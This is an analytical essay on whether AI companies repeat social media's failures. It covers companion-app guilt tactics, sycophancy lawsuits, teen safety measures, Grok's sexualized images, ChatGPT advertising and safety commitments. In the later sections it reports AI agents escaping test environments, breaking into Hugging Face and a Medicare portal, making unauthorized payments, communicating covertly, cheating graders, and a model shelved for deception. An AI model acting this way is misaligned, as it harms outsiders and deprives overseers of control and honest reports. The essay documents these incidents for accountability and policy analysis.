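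Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, sometimes use more direct methods to keep users from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (Julian De Freitas and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. The chatbots responded to about 40 percent of them with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving. When the researchers imitated these replies in experiments, people sent up to 14 times as many messages after saying goodbye. They stayed mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so the extra messages would be a very poor measure of satisfaction.

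The effects of heavy use are less certain. In early 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two studies, one surveying more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and the other following 981 people for four weeks. Most people used ChatGPT as an ordinary tool. But Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* reported that the top 10 percent of users by time spent tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent and less sociable. This may be because lonely people talk to chatbots more. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI says ChatGPT might be making its most frequent users more lonely* warns that feelings of loneliness often fluctuate and have many causes.

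OpenAI later searched a sample of conversations for signs of serious trouble. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users and signs of heightened emotional attachment in 0.15 percent. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to

800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000 people and

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1.2 million people.

Some people would have had these problems without ChatGPT, and the analysis can't show how many got worse because of it. OpenAI also took the sample after releasing the safer GPT-5, and published no comparable figure for the months when GPT-4o was the default.

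### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented friends. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of talking to one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, alleging that it had built a product that drew children into emotional and sexual relationships. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed and declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. More families sued that September.

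On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours of these conversations a day. It would also introduce age checks. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories with the characters.

Open-ended conversation was the core of the product, so this went further than anything Facebook or YouTube did for teenagers between 2017 and 2021. The company no longer had such conversations with minors to optimize, at least with those it could identify. But by its own count, minors were under 10 percent of its users, and the announcement did not change what it trained its chatbots to do with adults.

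Concern about reputation probably contributed to the decision, but by then it was hard to separate from legal risk. Character.AI faced several lawsuits over deaths and injuries, and the day before the announcement, two US senators had introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. In January 2026 the company agreed to settle with Garcia and other families, as did Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology and hired its founders.

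That same week, Kentucky became the first state to sue over harm from a chatbot when it filed a case against Character.AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). The complaint attacked the chatbots' human-like design. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported in May that some companies had already begun changing their policies to prepare for investigations.

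### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a California teenager, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and killed himself in April. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and gave him instructions. He died two weeks before the notorious update, so OpenAI could not have prevented his death by catching that version in testing.

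His parents sued in August 2025. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, so they were least reliable for the people who used ChatGPT most intensively. At the end of September it introduced parental controls, including alerts if a child seemed to be in danger. By January 2026 it was also estimating users' ages in most markets so it could apply stricter settings to those it believed were under 18.

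Seven more suits followed in November 2025. The plaintiffs' lawyers allege that OpenAI engineered GPT-4o to maximize engagement through its memory of past chats, its imitation of empathy and its sycophancy (Social Media Victims Law Center, *Read the latest updates on social media addiction lawsuits in 2026*). The Times investigation gives this some support, since it found that OpenAI tracked daily return rates and released HH partly because users liked it. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI set out to make the model flatter people. OpenAI's explanation that it weighted the signals wrongly fits the same facts, and the quick reversal fits that explanation better than it fits a deliberate plan.

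Governments joined in over the following year.

| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | 42 attorneys general send AI companies a letter demanding safeguards against sycophancy and delusional outputs |
| January 2026 | Kentucky sues Character.AI |
| June 1, 2026 | Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, and also sues Altman |
| June 12, 2026 | News breaks that a coalition of attorneys general is investigating OpenAI |
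| September 2026 | British Columbia sues OpenAI |
| October 14, 2026 | Eight more states sue OpenAI |

Florida's complaint focuses on the allegation that the chatbot agrees with users to keep them talking, because longer conversations produce more data and make purchases more likely, according to ArcaMax. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reported that the 42-state inquiry also covers ChatGPT's agreeable tone and features that encourage engagement. OpenAI said it was cooperating, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026).

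Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed the October cases in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win people's trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some users to hurt themselves or others. *'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that it wanted rules for the whole industry, "not just one company". Meta had also called for industry-wide rules after its own settlement.

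Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) noted that all the incidents in the states' complaints may have taken place before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. Fixing a product doesn't cancel liability for earlier harm, but it could affect what a court orders OpenAI to do.

### A test of ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026, promising stronger default protections, alerts to parents about dangerous conversations, and less friend-like behavior from the model. Making the model less friend-like affects how it responds to everything a teenager writes, so this change is closer to the training objective than a parental control is.

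Common Sense Media's research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, tested ChatGPT for Teens with more than 4,000 prompts before and after its launch and rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for anyone under 18. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay, but that no alert arrived when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. Some protections had worsened since the launch. *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that ChatGPT also still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting and behaved like a friend who was always available.

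The overall rating is a judgment by a group that campaigns for stricter rules, and a dozen new accounts are too few to estimate how often alerts fail for real families. But the missing alerts are hard to excuse, because parents who have linked their account to a child's will reasonably assume that nothing is wrong if they get no alert. Arturo Béjar's team had found similar failures in Instagram's protections for teenagers.

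### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On August 14, 2025, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document, more than 200 pages long, that set out what the company's chatbots could say. It allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. It called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

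A US senator opened an investigation the next day. Within two weeks, 44 attorneys general had written to Meta and other AI companies, citing the permission for chatbots to flirt with children as young as eight, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids* (2025). At the end of August, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers and to avoid romantic conversations with them. It also limited which AI characters teenagers could use. In October it announced parental controls, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to the characters altogether until it had a new version ready.

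Meta deleted the worst rule before the public had read it. Concern for its reputation could hardly have made it act faster, but Meta gave up little, since no company would want to defend the rule in public. It gave up more by suspending the characters, which took a product away from teenagers just as New Mexico was about to bring Meta to trial. The judge's order there now bans romantic chatbot conversations with minors, so Meta can't go back to allowing them in that state.

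Meta did not say that it had changed its broader goals for the chatbots. In a separate story that August, Reuters cited two people familiar with meetings in which Mark Zuckerberg had earlier criticized managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the companions boring. If their account is right, the permissive rules came partly from pressure to make the chatbots more engaging, and deleting a paragraph would not have removed that pressure.

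### The sexualized images made with Grok

Grok is xAI's chatbot, available inside X. In late December 2025, users discovered that they could reply to a woman's photograph and ask Grok to show her wearing a bikini or less. Grok posted the resulting pictures publicly, including some of children.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, the campaign group that X had once sued, examined a random sample of 20,000 images from the 11 days after December 29. It estimated that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in that time, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. That works out at

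3,000,000 ÷ (11 × 24 × 60) = 189 images a minute.

The group counted pictures of people in underwear or swimwear but did not have the users' requests. Its total therefore includes some images of invented or consenting people and does not measure the number of victims.

X first responded on January 9 by restricting image generation through Grok's account on X to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this merely made creating unlawful images a premium service. Five days later, X said it would stop Grok's account from putting real people in revealing clothing for all users, including subscribers, and would block such requests in places where the images were illegal. When Reuters reporters tested Grok later that month, it still produced sexualized images for most of their requests, even when they told it the person had not consented.

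Regulators moved much faster than they had against Facebook. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within days, then restored access within weeks, after X promised safeguards. Ofcom, the British regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12, California's attorney general opened one on January 14, and the European Commission followed on January 26. Britain and the EU already had laws that covered the platform, and the images were public, so nobody needed a whistleblower to prove they existed.

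X changed its features and rules to limit who could make the images, where, and of whom. The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had loosened its limits on sexual material to attract users before the scandal, and that Musk had promoted "user active seconds", a measure of the time people spend with the chatbot. Neither X nor xAI announced any change to the goal of increasing use. Musk had already accepted the loss of many of Twitter's advertisers, so embarrassment was unlikely to influence him much, and X made its main concession only after two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had begun its investigation.

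### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI, meanwhile, adopted advertising, the business model that had tied the platforms' income to people's attention. In January 2026 it announced a test of advertisements for American adults on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers or see people's conversations. It said it would not show advertisements to users it believed were under 18, or beside subjects such as mental health and politics. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

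By March, OpenAI reported that advertising had not affected its measures of consumer trust. Advertising revenue reached an annual rate of $1 billion in under 200 days, and ads had spread to more than 40 countries by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI has more than a billion weekly users, so it earns less than $1 per user a year from ads, compared with Meta's roughly $55 per daily user. The comparison is rough because weekly users are less active on average than daily ones, but it shows how much room OpenAI has to sell more ads.

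Advertisers are already getting brand safety controls. OpenAI tries to keep advertisements out of conversations with emotionally vulnerable people and lets some advertisers exclude particular phrases, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). This is better in one respect than YouTube's response in 2017, because OpenAI earns nothing directly from showing an advertisement to someone in distress. But moving advertisements doesn't change the conversations, just as it didn't change the videos on YouTube. OpenAI can also still earn money from a person who comes to ChatGPT every night for comfort, since that person may see advertisements when asking about something else, such as shoes.

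OpenAI can keep its promise about time spent and still train or select models that bring people back on more days, and each visit is another chance to show an advertisement. In most campaigns, advertisers now bid for clicks or other results, such as sales, so a long conversation that produces no such result earns little. This weakens OpenAI's incentive to prolong conversations, but not its incentive to encourage more of them, especially ones in which people are deciding what to buy.

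OpenAI voluntarily promised not to train its models to increase the time users spend on them, and it could drop that promise, as the platforms dropped many of theirs. While the promise stands, states could use it as evidence that OpenAI misled consumers if the company's internal records showed that it did train its models that way.

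## What the platform record predicts for AI companies

No law requires OpenAI to keep its promise about time spent in ChatGPT, and AI companies have made similar promises about much more dangerous matters. The platforms' history supports five predictions about how these companies will behave. It is easy to say afterwards that a company did too little, so the table gives an observation that would refute each prediction.

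| Prediction | Evidence from the platforms | What would refute it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies quickly fix outputs that embarrass them in public | Google changed its advertising controls within days in 2017 | Companies leave notorious outputs alone for months | Holds |
| They are slow to change training goals that reward engagement or approval | Facebook refused ranking fixes that would noticeably reduce its main engagement measure | Companies give up a measurable amount of use without a legal threat | Mostly holds for chatbots; doubtful for agents |
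| They offer optional tools before they change defaults | Instagram's tools for teenagers were mostly optional until 2024 | Companies usually start with protective defaults | Mixed |
| They withdraw promises when politics or competition shifts | Meta loosened its rules two weeks before Trump returned to office | Companies keep costly promises after rivals have dropped theirs | Holds for Anthropic's promise to pause |
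| Costly changes last mainly where the law requires them | The FTC's 2019 order still binds Meta | A costly voluntary change lasts five years and survives a change of government | Too early to tell |

The chatbot scandals mostly fit the platform pattern. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update within days but kept trying to increase daily use, and it introduced parental controls before it began estimating users' ages. Character.AI was an exception, since it banned open-ended chat for minors. How companies handle models that deceive people or break into computers is a harder test, because the damage could be far greater and users may never notice it.

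### OpenAI's misbehaving agents

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, for example by searching websites and running code. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on July 20 and said so publicly the next day, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

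OpenAI was much slower to admit to an incident that few outsiders had noticed. From mid-May, its agents made over 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it in early September. Fortune (2026) reports that employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed anyone, which does not address the employees' claim about executives. It said the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, and promised standards for disclosure.

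The first six reports under the new standards came out by September 17 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). A month later the list had 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Most had happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. On June 26, for instance, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it, and OpenAI found out in September.

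Another agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Jasper Jackson writes in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026) that OpenAI seemingly did not tell officials for weeks.

Part of the delay came from weak monitoring, which left OpenAI unaware of some problems. It has since extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation. But it did know about the German forum, and it treated disclosure as optional until journalists forced it. OpenAI responded quickly once outsiders knew that something had gone wrong, but it was much slower to tell them.

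### Changing what agents learn

Agents, like chatbots, learn from rewards, and an automated grader scores each attempt at a task. If the grader checks only the answer, cheating can earn a reward. Forlini describes a model that got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital data without permission. The grader did not consistently flag this. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that OpenAI's training had probably rewarded successful cheating, making further cheating more likely.

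In an invented example, an agent can solve a hard task honestly 20 percent of the time and by cheating 90 percent of the time. A right answer earns 1 point, so honest work earns 0.2 points on average and cheating earns 0.9. If the grader catches a share c of the cheats and gives them nothing, cheating earns

0.9 × (1 − c),

and honesty pays better only when the grader catches more than 78 percent. Suppose the agent also gets half a point for stopping and admitting that it could not solve the task. Honest work then earns 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 points, and the grader needs to catch only a little over a third of the cheats.

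On August 26, five weeks after tracing the break-in to its models, OpenAI said it was making both kinds of change. It was expanding its use of graders that judge how a model did a task and also reward it for recognizing a broken task or stopping safely. Facebook took three years to stop rewarding the angry reaction. OpenAI also made its new safeguards compulsory. It cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation. After the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

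OpenAI responded faster than the platforms' history would suggest, but the circumstances favored a fast response. A company that sells agents to businesses gains little from an agent that fakes its results or attacks strangers' computers, whereas many people enjoy a chatbot's flattery. OpenAI also could not have offered an optional tool, because the agents were running in its own research systems, where no customer could have switched one on.

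The response was also expensive. OpenAI paused work on its main product, which no company in the platform cases did. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on August 18 that the company had paused training its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to both the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused training again in September after another model escaped from a restricted environment, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

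Concern for its reputation probably contributed to OpenAI's new caution. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, lists former researchers' warnings and employees' resignations among the events that preceded it. Siddiqui also reports that OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. A pause in training may have freed capacity the company needed anyway.

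### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had done badly in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It was more persistent than earlier models, but more prone to deception and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do.

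This decision is the best evidence against a pessimistic reading of the platforms' history. Persistence is valuable to a company that sells agents, because customers want agents that finish the job. OpenAI gave up the release a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. It acted on its own test results, before the public could complain about the model. In May 2025, after the sycophantic update, OpenAI had promised that bad behavior could block a release, and 16 months later it held one back.

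Reputation and politics could still explain part of the decision. The Hugging Face break-in had happened only two months earlier, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. Jackson, who gives OpenAI credit for the decision, notes signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The delay was also short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195*.

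On the day OpenAI announced the delay, the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, reported on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI was still selling. In simulations, Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier models. Jackson concludes that governments should assess models before release, because a company under competitive pressure can't be relied on to choose a delay every time. The US government had already taken a step in that direction in June, when it asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and let the government approve access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

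### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy described levels of dangerous AI ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it could not put the safeguards in place in time.

On February 24, 2026, the company dropped that commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

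- Tests often could not establish whether a model had reached a given level, so the results were weak evidence for persuading other companies or governments to act.
- Politicians had come to favor competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway in the US federal government.
- Anthropic might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organization RAND, which found that the highest level of protection against theft of a model was "currently not possible".

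One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. By its own account, the company withdrew the promise because of both politics and competition.

The promise had been weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level without equivalent ones. The old policy also created a bad incentive, because a company that must pause when its model reaches a level has a reason to decide that the model hasn't reached it. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had, and it now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Williams and Freund conclude that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to make a commitment it would not follow, but they worry that other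 companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments by AI companies worthless.

Under the new policy, Anthropic depends more on its reputation to hold it to its plans. Williams and Freund note that the old promise meant releasing a model without adequate safeguards would do more damage to Anthropic's reputation. The new policy lists public safety goals that Anthropic describes as nonbinding. Anthropic says that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, but it sets the goals and grades its own progress.

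Critics raised the broken promise again just before Anthropic sold shares to the public. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organizers also cited the February change. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and the Center counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

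Investors bought the shares anyway. The Associated Press reported that they closed 17 percent above the offer price on their first day of trading, November 19. They fell below the offer price within a week, but Fortune reported that they were about 45 percent above it on December 4. The price might have been higher without the statement, and it doesn't show how customers or staff reacted. The underlying dispute is about strategy. Anthropic believes that if it fell behind, it would lose its ability to do safety research and less careful companies would take the lead. Its critics think that a company with those fears should not be speeding up the race.

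OpenAI now makes a similar argument about competition. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarizes a post in which the company says a developer that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI wants all developers to prove their safeguards before they go beyond agreed limits, but does not say exactly where the limits should be. Meta likewise made its strictest protections for teenagers depend on its rivals.

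### Reporting and whistleblower laws

Anthropic no longer promises to pause, but it still has to publish a safety framework. It names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act as sources of such requirements. The requirements also apply to companies that never made a promise. But they let developers decide much of what goes into the framework, so a company could comply with a weak one.

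SB 53, as passed in 2025, also gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's emergency services office. It forbids them from punishing employees who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger, though it mainly protects staff whose jobs involve dealing with such risks. An employee who comes across evidence of a danger by chance may not be protected.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. California's definition covers deaths, injuries and other catastrophic harm, as well as a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. The EU code, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The agents on the German forum didn't fit cleanly into either category, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure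 framework within weeks*.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) lists several other points a reporting system has to settle, including who must report and to whom, whether near misses count, whether informants can stay anonymous, how the authorities enforce the duty to report, and what happens after a report. OpenAI's page of incidents includes near misses, which is a strength, but OpenAI chooses what to put on it and can stop adding to it.

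These legal duties are all too new to show whether they make safety measures last longer. OpenAI's voluntary measures are only months old. In November the company said it was monitoring all internal use of models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. If it still does so in 2031, even though no law requires it and cheaper rivals don't do it, the prediction that measures last longer when the law requires them will look much weaker.

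### Schneier and Sanders's case for the parallel

The best-known argument that AI will repeat social media's mistakes predates nearly all of these events. Schneier (2024), in *Let’s Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, an essay that the security expert wrote with Nathan Sanders, identified five features of social media that had harmed society and that AI shares:

- Advertising rewards a company for holding people's attention. In a conversation, users may also be unable to tell whether a chatbot recommends a product because it is good or because someone paid.
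- Surveillance makes advertising more valuable, and a personal assistant needs to know even more about its user than a social network does.
- Virality spreads falsehoods, which AI can produce cheaply and in any quantity.
- Lock-in keeps people from leaving, because a new assistant would not know them.
- Monopoly lets a company treat its users badly once they have nowhere else to go.

They concluded that the biggest mistake was leaving social media unregulated. Their remedies included disclosure rules for companies, limits on advertising, stronger antitrust enforcement, and AI that governments would build for the public.

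The forecast about advertising has come true, though OpenAI promises that advertisers will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Lock-in is real for people who think of a chatbot as a partner, but business users seem freer to leave, and some threatened to do so within a day of the Astra delay. The forecast of monopoly fits less well so far, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's company all compete with OpenAI. Schneier and Sanders wanted more competition as a remedy, so that companies would treat users better, but Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its promise to pause. More rivals could improve prices and privacy while making each company less willing to delay a dangerous model.

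The best reply to the essay is that people are much more alert this time. When a Marketplace interviewer said that AI faced more skepticism than social media had at first, Sanders agreed. The essay also called this the one big difference, because the public already knew what could go wrong. The early laws on safety frameworks support that view. California passed one less than three years after ChatGPT appeared, whereas Facebook was 14 years old when the state passed its privacy act.

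Awareness has not been enough to make the US Congress act, though. Carlton and Neikrie (2023) described a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which members of both parties agreed that they must not repeat their failure over social media. In December 2025, Sanders and Schneier (2025) argued again, in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*, that the outcome depended on choices that politicians, executives and citizens had yet to make. In early 2026, Anthropic still found that there had been little federal progress on safety.

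### Subscribers and business customers

Advertising gave the platforms a reason to prolong every visit. An AI company's subscriber pays the same amount however long the visit lasts, and the company has to pay for the computing power behind each additional answer. If an hour of use cost OpenAI $1, a customer on the $200 monthly plan would leave it $180 after 20 hours and $100 after 100 hours. A company that earns its money from flat-rate subscriptions has less reason to encourage compulsive use.

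An AI company that sells subscriptions still needs people to renew, so it has a reason to please them, and flattery pleases many people. Business customers may be a better influence. A bank that gives an agent access to its accounts has a lot to lose if the agent deceives it, and it can test rival models before it buys. But customers push mainly for protection against harm to themselves. If a model served the bank perfectly but could also help someone else make a weapon, the bank would have no reason as a customer to complain.

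### Liability for a model's own words

A chatbot composes its own answers, so an AI company may be unable to use Section 230, the defense that defeated the Rohingya plaintiffs. The company could argue that the user's request shaped the answer, but that argument is harder to make about an agent that broke into a website nobody had asked it to enter.

If courts agree, legal pressure could change AI products sooner than it changed the platforms. The New Mexico judge declined to order changes to Meta's ranking partly because of Section 230. That law might not stop a judge from ordering a company to change how it trains a chatbot, although the company could still invoke the First Amendment. The eight states' lawsuits against OpenAI may test this.

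### Companies that publish their own failures

AI companies publish some of their worst results themselves, whereas the public learned about Facebook's research from a leak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew 24 incidents from public documents for its *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post.

Such openness lets outsiders criticize a company before anyone is hurt, but it can make the most open company look the worst. A reader could take METR's numbers to mean that Anthropic's models misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's, when Anthropic may simply have described more cases. If journalists and customers draw that conclusion, companies will have a reason to publish less, as Meta's researchers say Meta did after Haugen's disclosures.

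Voluntary reports can also be incomplete. OpenAI and Anthropic later admitted that their agents had done more than the companies first disclosed, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. Outside researchers traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites in September, including a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher (Fortune, 2026).

### Disasters too rare to learn from

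Reputation works best when failures are frequent, visible and small enough to survive. Facebook went through many scandals, and each gave it another chance to change. An AI company might go years without causing a disaster and then cause one too large to repair.

Suppose a company's practices carry a 1 percent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance that it gets through ten years without one is

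0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, or 90 percent.

A rival that spends enough on safety to cut the yearly risk to 0.1 percent has a 99 percent chance of the same clean record. After ten years, customers and investors would most likely see two companies with no disasters, one with lower costs. Although one company's risk was ten times as high, publicity would give neither a reason to pay for safer practices.

Near misses can supply some of the missing experience. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" and changed its training, monitoring and plans for new models in response. But a near miss is useful only if someone recognizes it. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen an agent using an unauthorized message board. The managers who dealt with a related system failure in early July did not know how much the agents had been communicating, and let the tests resume.
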